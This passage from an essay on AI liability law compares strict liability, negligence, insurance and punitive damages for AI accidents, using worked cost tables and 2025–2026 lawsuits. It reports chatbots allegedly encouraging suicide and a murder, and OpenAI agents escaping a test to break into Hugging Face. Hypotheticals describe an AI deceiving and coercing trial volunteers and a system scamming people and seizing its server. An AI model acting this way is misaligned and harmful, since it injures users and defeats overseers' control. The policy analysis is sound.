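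However, he treats both beliefs as reasonable, and a government that fears developers are mistaken mainly wants fewer accidents. Higher damages can also reduce accidents. The developer that puts the risk at 0.1% will take basic precautions if damages exceed $4 billion, and extensive ones if they exceed $25 billion. But even fivefold damages would lead a developer that correctly puts the risk at 1% to waste $6 million on extensive precautions. To choose the right multiple, lawmakers would need to know how dangerous the systems are and how far developers underestimate the danger. Higher damages would also be worth little to people the accident would kill.

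### Insurers as a second estimator

An insurer can change which precautions a developer takes without changing the developer's estimate of the risk. Suppose the developer puts the chance of the $1 billion accident without precautions at 0.1%, its insurer puts it at 5%, and the premium equals the damages the insurer expects to pay. Cover would cost $50 million with no precautions, $25 million with basic ones and $5 million with extensive ones. Adding the cost of the precautions brings the totals to $50 million, $27 million and $17 million, so the developer would take extensive precautions even though it thinks they are a waste of money.

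This developer would not buy the policy voluntarily, because it would pay $50 million for cover it considers worth $1 million. The insurer must also be able to check the developer's precautions. If the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, precautions save it no money, and it may take less care than it would without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

The insurer's estimate also has to be better than the developer's. A developer who can choose among many insurers will prefer the cheapest quote, which tends to come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk. Trout reports that experienced insurers guard against this by charging more for uncertain risks. European rules also require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. Under that test, an insurer would need capital for an accident with a yearly chance of 1% or 5%,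 but not for one with a chance of 0.1% by itself. Insurance regulators would therefore face the same dispute over how likely an AI accident is.

Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a developer's work, make the developer pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to pay if the developer breaks the terms of the policy. They can fund safety research, and some have lobbied for stricter regulation. They can also make particular precautions a condition of cover. Such a condition is much like a prescriptive rule, except that a private company writes it and can change it when the policy is renewed. If insurance is compulsory and no insurer will cover a system, the developer can't release it, so insurers have a power similar to an approval agency's.

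Trout examined when insurance reduces harm overall, despite moral hazard. He found that it has the most potential to do so for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because the market gives developers little reason to prevent them. It has much less potential, he found, for small, frequent accidents and those that harm customers. In his view, insurers can correct for developers' optimism and short-term thinking, and support safety research that no single developer wants to pay for. He had expected developers' inability to pay damages to be the main reason for requiring insurance, but decided that other problems mattered more.

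He doesn't expect the market to provide this cover, so he recommends a narrow requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. An insurer owned by a single developer would not satisfy the requirement. A joint insurer would not have to underprice risk to compete for business, and each developer would have a reason to worry about the others' carelessness.

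Trout's model is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread good practice. Plants must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's jointly owned insurer, which uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation. But a conventional insurer already covered the plants' liability to outsiders before Three Mile Island, and the accident still happened. The industry also had a federal regulator that could revoke a plant's licence, so its record is not evidence that insurance alone can keep plants safe. An insurer owned by AI developers could also share their optimism, especially if they all underestimated the same danger.

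### What insurers would cover

As 2026 approached, most businesses had no insurance policy that specifically mentioned AI. Trout reports that brokers still expected existing policies for technology errors, general liability and cyber incidents to pay for most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. Courts usually read unclear wording in the customer's favour.

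Insurers were starting to close that gap. More were writing AI exclusions into their policies, and Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, was preparing to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo, and established insurers such as Chubb and Munich Re, were selling policies specifically for AI, but these policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving AI products.

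Catastrophic AI harm was largely uninsured. Existing policies almost certainly excluded war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limited the payment for any one claim. Trout estimates that a single company could assemble at most about $20 billion of cover, so a $1 billion accident would have been small enough to insure. But if the accident was a power-grid failure, the exclusions would probably have applied, and the developer would again have chosen its precautions based on its own estimate of the risk.

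### The agreement liability needs

A court can apply ordinary negligence law to an AI accident without new legislation, but most changes that would strengthen liability need someone to agree to them first.

Strict liability needs the least legislation. Weil told Filan that judges could impose it by classifying the training and release of some AI systems as abnormally dangerous, a category that already includes blasting. He thought this would be a modest legal change but an unlikely one, because judges would first have to be persuaded that AI was that dangerous. A judge, rather than a legislature, would then have to assess the disputed risk.

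Larger damages would be harder to obtain. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss. Weil wants courts to award them without proof of recklessness if an accident could easily have been much worse. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago for basing punitive damages on deterrence, but courts did not adopt their approach. "You should not expect the courts are going to follow my advice here," Weil said. A state legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, although the constitutional limits might still be an obstacle.

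Compulsory insurance would need legislation too. Weil suggests that a regulator set the amount of cover according to the worst harm a system could do, and leave insurers to estimate the probability. Officials who disagreed about whether the chance of that harm was 0.1% or 5% could then agree on $1 billion of cover. They would still have to agree on the worst case, and people who expect very different things from AI will also disagree about that.

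Strict liability can still attract votes from people who disagree about the danger. A legislator who puts the risk at 0.1% may support it because she expects developers to agree and spend nothing on precautions, while a colleague who puts the risk at 5% may support it because he expects them to take extensive precautions. Neither has to persuade the other, which is an advantage over a rule that specifies the precautions.

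But under strict liability, the colleague also has to trust developers' judgement of the risk. Suppose he thinks they will either agree with him or put the risk at 0.1%. If they agree, strict liability loses nothing, and if they don't, it loses $33 million. A rule requiring basic precautions, used instead of liability, would lose $10 million by his estimate. He should therefore prefer the rule if he thinks there is more than about a 30% chance that developers are that optimistic. Many of the people most worried about AI think developers underestimate the danger, so they have good reason to want a rule even if they could get strict liability.

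## What courts must decide after a harm

After an accident, the victims and the developer no longer need to agree on how likely it was. But the law compensates a victim only if it recognises the kind of loss she suffered. She must also identify who is responsible and prove that their conduct caused the loss. Unless liability is strict, she must prove carelessness as well or, in most product cases, a defect. The court then sets an amount. The scientific dispute about AI risk can return at some of these steps as a dispute about proof.

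### Losses that nobody has to pay for

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. It usually doesn't cover purely financial loss or emotional distress alone unless the two sides have a special relationship, such as a contract. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a 1931 New York case in which accountants carelessly prepared an audit for a client. A lender relied on the audit and lost money, but could not recover it from the accountants.

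This rule can leave the victims of an autonomous agent with nobody to sue. In Weil's example of an agent that turns to fraud to make its user's business profitable, the victim can't sue the agent because it is not a legal person. The developer isn't liable for deceit because it didn't intend to deceive anyone. Even if it tested the agent carelessly, it had no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares the developer's position under current law to that of a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot makes plausible remarks about the market. The trader owes nothing to people who lose money by following the parrot's advice.

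Even the obvious victim of a break-in may go uncompensated. If an AI agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, the company may still spend a great deal on investigating and protecting itself. Ramakrishnan thinks tort law currently offers no remedy for that expense.

This problem is about which losses deserve compensation, so more research on AI wouldn't solve it. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He finds some support in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let the victim of a fraud sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee responsible. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee was a fraud risk.

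The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Hawley and Murphy, would fill part of the gap and cover operators as well as developers. MeriTalk reports that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and that federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offenders. Courts would no longer have to look for a human who intended the hack, but they would have to decide whether a developer had reason to know what its agent could do. A developer that had sincerely thought hacking unlikely would contest that, reopening the argument about risk in court. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, a frontier developer would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to know.

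### Who is responsible

An agent's behaviour may depend on the company that trained the model, another company that customised it, and the user who gave it a task. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had earlier tried this argument, according to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq. It told a Canadian tribunal that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible.

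AB 316 doesn't impose strict liability. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or put part of the blame on someone else. Some claimants read more into the law than it contains. In May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT had allegedly given him about combining drugs. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026), their complaint argues that once plaintiffs prove that an AI product harmed them, the defendants are liable "no matter how clever, independent, willful" or rebellious the product may be.

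The first major American ruling on who can be held responsible came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the wrongful-death suit that prompted Frazier's article. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. Google argued that it had not provided the chatbot, but in 2025 the judge allowed the claim against it to proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying language model and that the model made the app defective. Moody's, the ratings and risk-analysis company, notes that this could expose model developers to suits over other companies' products.

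The judge also refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. AI companies have generally not relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's thinks this is probably because the AI companies' own systems help create the content.

Tracing a harm to a particular model is hardest when the developer has given away the model's weights. If a criminal runs the model on his computer to attack a hospital, the hospital may never find out which model he used. If he had used it through the developer's service, the developer could look up what he did in its logs. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive, since a release that is harder to control is also harder to trace. He thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury can treat a risky release as careless.

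### Proving the cause

In the chatbot suicide cases, the victims' families know what the chatbot wrote but have to prove what effect it had. This can be harder than proving harm from a computer break-in, where the company can often point to a date, a stolen file and a server log. The family of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI replied that he was already mentally ill.

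Causation is harder to decide when a user kills someone else. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg murdered his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then killed himself, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Their estates brought separate suits. In April 2026, a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The judge reasoned that a court could reach different conclusions about whether ChatGPT caused the suicide and whether it caused the murder.

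Under negligence, the victim must prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not just that the model did. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim has to show that the test would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Weil thinks the opacity of AI models makes this so difficult that liability should be strict. The court therefore has to settle the same dispute about what precautions achieve. The evidence may also disappear. OpenAI said, for example, that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available.

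Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would otherwise shut out a whole class of deserving victims. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for instance, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi went further. He held that if conduct is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

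That approach works less well for harms spread across many people. Suppose bad advice from a chatbot raises the number of accidental overdoses in a state from 1,000 a year to 1,300. If the victims' families have only these statistics, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular overdose is 300 in 1,300, or 23%. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, so every family loses and the developer pays nothing for the 300 overdoses it caused. If the number rises to 2,100 instead, the chance is 52%. Every family could then win, and the developer would pay for 2,100 overdoses although it caused only 1,100. Chat logs can be better evidence than the statistics, but many harms from AI, such as a slow loss of skill among doctors who rely on it, would leave no such record.

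Courts have sometimes divided liability among companies when victims couldn't tell which one had harmed them. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy to recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), the law professor Anat Lior considers market-share liability extremely well suited to AI. But AI models differ greatly in their safeguards, whereas DES was much the same whichever company made it. A developer with a fifth of the market would pay for a fifth of all the harm, including harm from less careful rivals' models. Its own precautions would reduce its liability by only a fifth of the harm they prevented.

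### Fault, defects and malfunctions

To decide whether a developer was careless, a court has to judge what the developer should have known and done before the harm. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o ahead of a Google launch. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed.

Courts in California now handle Raine together with eleven other cases against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the cases. In four of those eight, the families also accuse the company of breaking the state's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If they prove this, the breach may itself count as negligence. The court would then not have to weigh the burdens and benefits of a precaution, because the legislature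 has already prohibited the conduct.

Product liability is another route if a chatbot counts as a product. The judge in Garcia treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) warns that the case could depend on that description. The AI LEAD Act would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office.

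Product liability generally covers products that a company sells or distributes. At a Senate hearing described in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), Hawley presented the Hugging Face break-in as the sort of failure that would lead to recalls or lawsuits in other industries. But OpenAI had not released the model involved. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence, unlike product liability, can cover accidents during internal use.

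Ramakrishnan also wants to make negligence easier to prove. Normally a claimant needs some evidence of carelessness before a judge will let a jury decide the case, and getting it may require company documents and an expert witness. Under his malfunction doctrine, proof that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough to let the jury find the developer careless, though the jury wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. Courts already draw similar inferences from accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been careless.

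A court could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates people's clear expectations of safety. Encouraging a child to commit suicide would meet either definition. Ramakrishnan thinks the doctrine would especially help victims who cannot find an expert willing to testify, since many outside specialists used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models.

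His doctrine assumes that such behaviour usually results from carelessness. Weil argues that current science can neither predict nor prevent some dangerous behaviour, and that a malfunction of this kind is weak evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model with a large risk of such behaviour can itself be careless. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour could not be predicted or prevented.

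He therefore disagrees with Weil's prediction that courts won't ask whether a company should have released its system at all. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If courts treat AI models the same way, negligence will be less narrow than Weil fears. But judges and juries will then have to decide whether a product was worth its risks, as an official does under an approval system.

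The amount of ordinary damages depends on the victim's loss, so a court can set it without estimating how likely the accident was. Punitive damages usually depend on proof of recklessness, so the allegations about rushed testing matter to the Raine family even if a malfunction alone could prove negligence. The parties in Garcia settled in January 2026, along with those in four related cases, so no jury will decide these questions in Garcia.

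### If one harm in five leads to payment

Modest obstacles at each step can together leave most valid claims unpaid. If valid claims had a 72.5% chance of passing each of the five steps, only one in five would end in payment. Other victims would never sue, because they didn't know what had harmed them or couldn't afford a lawyer.

Suppose that liability in the running example is strict, but only one harm in five leads to payment. A developer that faced a 5% chance of the $1 billion accident and took no precautions would expect to pay $10 million in damages instead of $50 million, so it would act as though the risk were 1%. The table shows the effect for all three probabilities.

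| True probability | Probability the developer acts on | Its choice | Loss to society compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | None | $0 |
| 1% | 0.2% | None | $3m |
| 5% | 1% | Basic | $10m |

A court can restore the incentive by dividing the harm by the chance of payment. If *p* is the probability of the accident, *H* the harm and *q* the chance that the developer has to pay, damages of *H*/*q* give an expected payment of

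*p* × *q* × (*H*/*q*) = *pH*

If *q* were one in five, the developer would owe $5 billion when a claim succeeded. At a true risk of 5%, it would again choose extensive precautions. Polinsky and Shavell recommended this way of setting punitive damages.

To use the formula, a court has to know what share of harms go uncompensated, which is difficult because many never reach a court. If courts multiplied damages by five but three harms in five led to payment, the developer would act as though the risk were three times its true size. If the true risk were 1%, it would waste $6 million on extensive precautions.

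The right multiple also varies with the kind of harm. Damages for a break-in that the victim can easily trace may need no increase, while damages for a small rise in overdoses might need a very large one. No multiple helps if the law doesn't recognise the loss, because there are no damages to multiply. Higher damages also make it more profitable for a developer to avoid detection. And with a multiple of five, the one-fifth of victims who win would receive five times their loss, while the rest would still get nothing.

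The higher damages can make the developer more careful only if it expects them when it chooses its precautions. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) therefore urged legislatures to consider setting out liability in advance. The developer must also be able to pay the $5 billion in damages, even though the accident itself cost only $1 billion.

Helping more victims prove their claims avoids some of these problems. In the example, a developer facing a 5% risk will choose extensive precautions as long as it must pay for more than half of the harms, because its chance of having to pay is then above 2.5%. Liability can therefore lead to the right precautions even if many harms go uncompensated.

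### Europe's easier proof

The European Union is making claims easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

The directive contains several presumptions, which a manufacturer can rebut. A court must presume that a product was defective if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the manufacturer failed to hand over evidence when ordered to. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The malfunction presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine but is stronger than his milder version, which allows but does not require a jury to infer carelessness.

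Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A company could not claim under it if an AI agent broke into its database.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although a member state may limit or exclude this defence. The test concerns the knowledge available, so a developer that put the risk at 0.1% would still have to pay if other researchers had published a way to find the fault. The result is less certain if experts had warned about that general kind of failure but nobody knew how to detect it in a particular model, because a court would have to decide how much the experts really knew.

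In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output. Weil thinks American victims will struggle to prove this link. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims remain under each country's own law.

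### Can courts judge AI?

A court has a narrower task than a regulator, which is the best reply to Frazier's doubt that judges have the expertise for AI cases. A court can examine one event using chat logs, company emails and witnesses, and doesn't have to predict everything a model might do.

Courts also don't need to understand every calculation inside a model. Ramakrishnan notes that courts judge human carelessness without understanding how the brain works. In a case about a dangerous car, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the number of accidents. Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that fact alone.

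This reply works well for a car that runs a red light, but less well when the court must decide how dangerous a model seemed before release. Suppose a judge initially finds the 0.1% and 5% views equally plausible. An accident without precautions is fifty times as likely if the 5% view is right, so after learning that one happened, she should give that view a probability of 98%. The legislature had no such evidence when it wrote its rule.

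But courts mostly see the systems that went wrong. If a hundred developers had independently released similar systems without precautions and exactly one had an accident, that record would be about three times as likely on the 0.1% view as on the 5% view. A judge who hears only about the accident will overestimate the danger. Under negligence, she must also decide what the developer should have believed before the accident, which is hard to judge fairly once she knows the outcome.

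Frazier's worry is strongest when claimants ask a court to control what a company does next. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community's health or safety. They want damages and civil penalties. They also want profits that, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states link to harmed young users. The states have not yet proved their allegations.

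The eight states suing OpenAI also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT. According to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (Report, 2026), one requested order would bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted this order would be setting a prescriptive rule about a future danger, and would have to decide what counts as adequate alignment while experts still disagree. Each state sued in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026), so eight judges could reach different answers about the same company's models.

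## Harms too large to be paid for

Even if courts recognise every loss and victims prove every claim, a developer can't pay more than it has. A company that couldn't pay the damages a court might award is judgment-proof, and has less reason to prevent the harm. A developer worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, whether the accident costs $100 million or $1 billion.

Under strict liability, a developer with assets *W* chooses the precaution that minimises

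*c(x) + p(x) × min(H, W)*

where min(*H*, *W*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The table applies this to the $1 billion accident when the true probability is 5% and the developer knows it. The lowest expected cost in each row is in bold.

| Developer's assets | Cost to it with no precautions | With basic precautions | With extensive precautions | Loss to society compared with the best choice |
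|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | **$2.5m** | $3.25m | $12.25m | $33m |
| $200m | $10m | **$7m** | $13m | $10m |
| $1bn | $50m | $27m | **$17m** | $0 |

A developer needs more than $80 million in assets before basic precautions are worth buying, and more than $500 million before extensive ones are. The two poorer developers in the table ignore the part of the loss that exceeds their assets and would fall on their victims, even though they haven't underestimated the danger.

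A prescriptive rule works better than liability for a company with little money, because the fine only has to be large enough to make taking the precaution cheaper than breaking the rule. If inspectors were certain to catch a violation, the $50 million developer would take extensive precautions to avoid a $10 million fine it could afford.

Trout thinks other problems matter more than developers being unable to pay for the harm they cause, because the largest AI developers control enormous assets. But he considers only losses up to about $20 billion, which commercial insurers could cover. A developer worth $100 billion that might cause a $1 trillion loss would still act as though the harm were a tenth of its true size. Its value might also collapse after the accident, because much of an AI company's value comes from profits that investors expect later.

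Weil told Filan that some harms are "practically non-compensable", including human extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working, and losses too large for any company or insurer to pay, such as a million deaths. He gave the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would count as a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that as $80 billion. The company's expected gain is $50 billion, which is less than the expected loss to everyone else, even before counting future generations. The company's owners would die too, but their deaths are a tiny part of the loss.

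### Oil wells and toxic waste

When an oil company goes bankrupt without plugging its wells, the state may have to pay to plug them. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas companies to buy bonds that cover such costs if the company doesn't pay. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure how companies had behaved when they could escape their debts through bankruptcy.

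Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't put off the requirement. This let Boomhower compare the output of companies that already needed a bond with the output of those that didn't yet. He also compared the industry before and after the change.

The proportion of companies leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points that year, from about 10%. Of the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Output from the smallest 80% fell by about 5%, and most of the lost output moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Companies that left the industry after the change abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%, and blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas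 uncontrollably, fell by 69%.

The figure for blowouts is the least certain, because it comes from comparing Texas with itself over time. Boomhower's online appendix, which uses neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, gives a fall of 51% with a wide margin of error. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out that some of the improvement came from the worst small drillers leaving, rather than from drillers becoming more careful. A similar requirement for AI might therefore make the industry safer partly by removing small developers.

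The hazardous-waste study by Akey and Appel found the reverse, that pollution rose after parent companies had less to lose. The 1998 decision changed the law in only part of the country, because some federal appeals courts already protected most parents from liability. Akey and Appel used data on 6,953 parent companies to compare plants across the two areas, both plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals. Where parents gained protection, plants cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15–17%. The subsidiaries least able to pay their debts accounted for most of the extra pollution, as the judgment-proof argument predicts.

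This matters for AI because a company can partly choose how much it has to lose. A rich developer could release a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets. Unless courts or legislators made the parent liable, the subsidiary would behave like the $50 million company in the table.

Both studies examine familiar hazards in industries that also had safety rules. They show that companies respond to how much they stand to lose, but they don't show how strongly an AI developer would respond to a remote chance of disaster.

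### Character.AI's creditors

Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Under the table's assumptions, a company of that size facing a 5% chance of a $1 billion accident would take basic precautions at most.

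The lawsuits may not have caused Character.AI's bankruptcy. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and that it blamed the cost of computing power and AI staff as well as legal expenses. But victims have the same difficulty getting paid when a company fails for other reasons.

F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reported in October that Character.AI was insolvent and that its January settlements with Garcia and four other families were neither final nor paid. Several states also have claims. In early December the company agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to license technology to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A judge is due to consider the sales on December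 7. The families will have to share whatever is left with the company's other creditors. They may recover more from Google, which they also sued and which can afford to pay.

The states asked the bankruptcy court for more than money. Their lawyer said they wanted any buyer to protect users' chat histories and improve the service's safety features. These prescriptive demands don't depend on how much money the company has left.

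### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of harm too large to compensate when they cause a smaller accident. He gave Filan the example of a company that asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred fall ill. They can sue for their injuries. But when the company released a system that would deceive and coerce people, it wasn't sure that the system would fail in such a limited way. Weil wants the court to add punitive damages for the much worse harm that the company risked.

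In its simplest form, the calculation resembles the one for victims who never sue. Let *r* be the probability of the uninsurable disaster, *L* its size, and *a* the probability of an accident small enough for the developer to pay for. If punitive damages are *rL*/*a* for each such accident, the developer expects to pay

*a* × (*rL*/*a*) = *rL*

which is the expected harm from the disaster. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, so its expected harm is $10 million. If the chance of a payable accident is 1%, punitive damages should be $1 billion. The developer would owe this on top of compensation, even if the accident itself did only $5 million of damage.

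In his full proposal, Weil would also put more of the punitive damages on accidents that a developer could prevent only by taking steps that make the disaster less likely. Suppose better methods for finding hidden goals in a model would have prevented both the clinical-trial deception and something far worse. The deception should then carry a large award, because a developer trying to avoid it would also reduce the larger risk. An accident caused by a mislabelled drug dose should carry a much smaller one.

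Besides the usual legal obstacles to punitive damages, American courts have no precedent for basing them on harm that might have happened but didn't.

### The disputed probability comes back

Strict liability allowed a legislature to avoid naming a probability, but a court using Weil's formula needs one, and experts disagree most about small probabilities. The table varies only the probability of the disaster and holds constant the $1 trillion loss and the 1% chance of an accident whose damages could be paid.

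| Probability of the disaster | Expected harm | Punitive damages for each payable accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | $10m |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10m | $1bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1bn | $100bn |

The lowest estimate of damages would be a minor expense for a large developer, but the highest would bankrupt most companies, so the judgment-proof problem returns. A developer with $20 billion would treat a $100 billion award as a $20 billion one, and would act as though a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster were 1 in 5,000.

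Weil expects each side to bring its own experts and the jury to choose between them, as juries already do with other difficult questions. He argues that the jury's question is narrower than the public dispute about AI. It has to decide how large a risk the developer should have seen in this particular system when releasing it, not how likely AI is to ever cause human extinction. The way the system failed is evidence about that risk, but he warns against reading too much into it, since the developer didn't know the failure was coming.

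He also thinks juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't lean consistently in one direction. What matters is the amount a developer expects to pay, and awards that are too high will offset those that are too low. This is reasonable if juries are wrong by 20% or 30%, but not if they are wrong by a factor of a hundred. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 100,000, half of all juries believe it is 1 in 1,000, and the other half believe it is 1 in 10 million. Both groups are wrong by a factor of a hundred, but the average award would be about $50 billion, which is 50 times too much, because the low awards can't fall below zero to offset the high ones.

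The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula. A court would use a checklist of the ways an AI might kill everyone, and damages would rise steeply with each item that applied to the accident. Weil thinks the weights are arbitrary and that many of the items, such as whether a system was improving itself, are matters of degree. He does think a legislature could enact a good formula if someone devised one with quantities that juries could estimate. But the legislature would then have to agree in advance on how much each sign of danger should add to damages, which is close to the agreement that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

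Without such a formula, a developer can't predict whether an accident will cost it $10 million or $100 billion, so it gets little guidance about how careful to be.

### When there is no warning

The remedy also depends on warning accidents, which are harms that are small enough to sue over but reveal a risk of something much worse. Weil's other example is a failed takeover, in which a system scams people to build up resources and perhaps seizes control of its server before someone shuts it down.

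He doesn't think many such accidents are needed. If a statute makes the damages clear in advance, developers only have to expect that a dangerous system will probably cause an accident they can pay for before it causes a disaster. Ideally, they would be so careful that no accident occurred. Filan thinks ten cases would be much better than one, because they would make juries' awards more predictable.

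The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face resembles the kind of accident Weil describes, since the agents escaped from a test and did little damage. But an accident that serves as a warning may not lead to a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan argues that the law gives a company no claim for the cost of investigating a harmless intrusion. If so, the company cannot win a case in which a court could add punitive damages.

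Filan's main concern was that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between. In that case, the formula would not work. If the chance of a payable accident were 0.01% instead of 1%, the award in the middle row of the table would have to rise from $1 billion to $100 billion. If the chance were zero, the developer would never pay anything. Weil accepted that nobody knows how often disasters would come with warnings. He said other policies would have to deal with any kinds of disaster that were unlikely to produce warnings.

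A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a disaster. In the middle row of the table, suppose a $1 million filter would cut the chance of a payable accident from 1% to 0.1% but leave the chance of a disaster unchanged. The developer's expected punitive damages would fall from $10 million to $1 million, so it would buy the filter. Suppose it could also spend $4 million on research that would halve the chances of both the accident and the disaster. The research would save the developer $5 million in expected punitive damages without the filter but only $500,000 with it, so a developer with the filter would skip research that would have removed $5 million of expected harm. The filter would also prevent most of the small accidents that would have served as warnings.

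Weil told Filan that he was worried about this. If a court learned that the filter had made accidents ten times rarer, it could raise the award to $10 billion, and the developer would gain nothing from the filter. But this would require the court to know what the filter did and the developer to be able to pay. Under Weil's condition, the court could instead award little for accidents that a developer can prevent without reducing the larger risk. That would remove much of the reward for buying the filter, but if similar filters could prevent every kind of small accident, the developer would face no charge for the disaster.

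### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance can correct for a developer's lack of money as well as its optimism. If the $50 million developer had to buy cover for the full $1 billion, at a premium that reflected its precautions, it would take extensive precautions, or stay out of the business if it couldn't afford to. It wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily even if it knew the true risk, because bankruptcy would spare it most of the loss.

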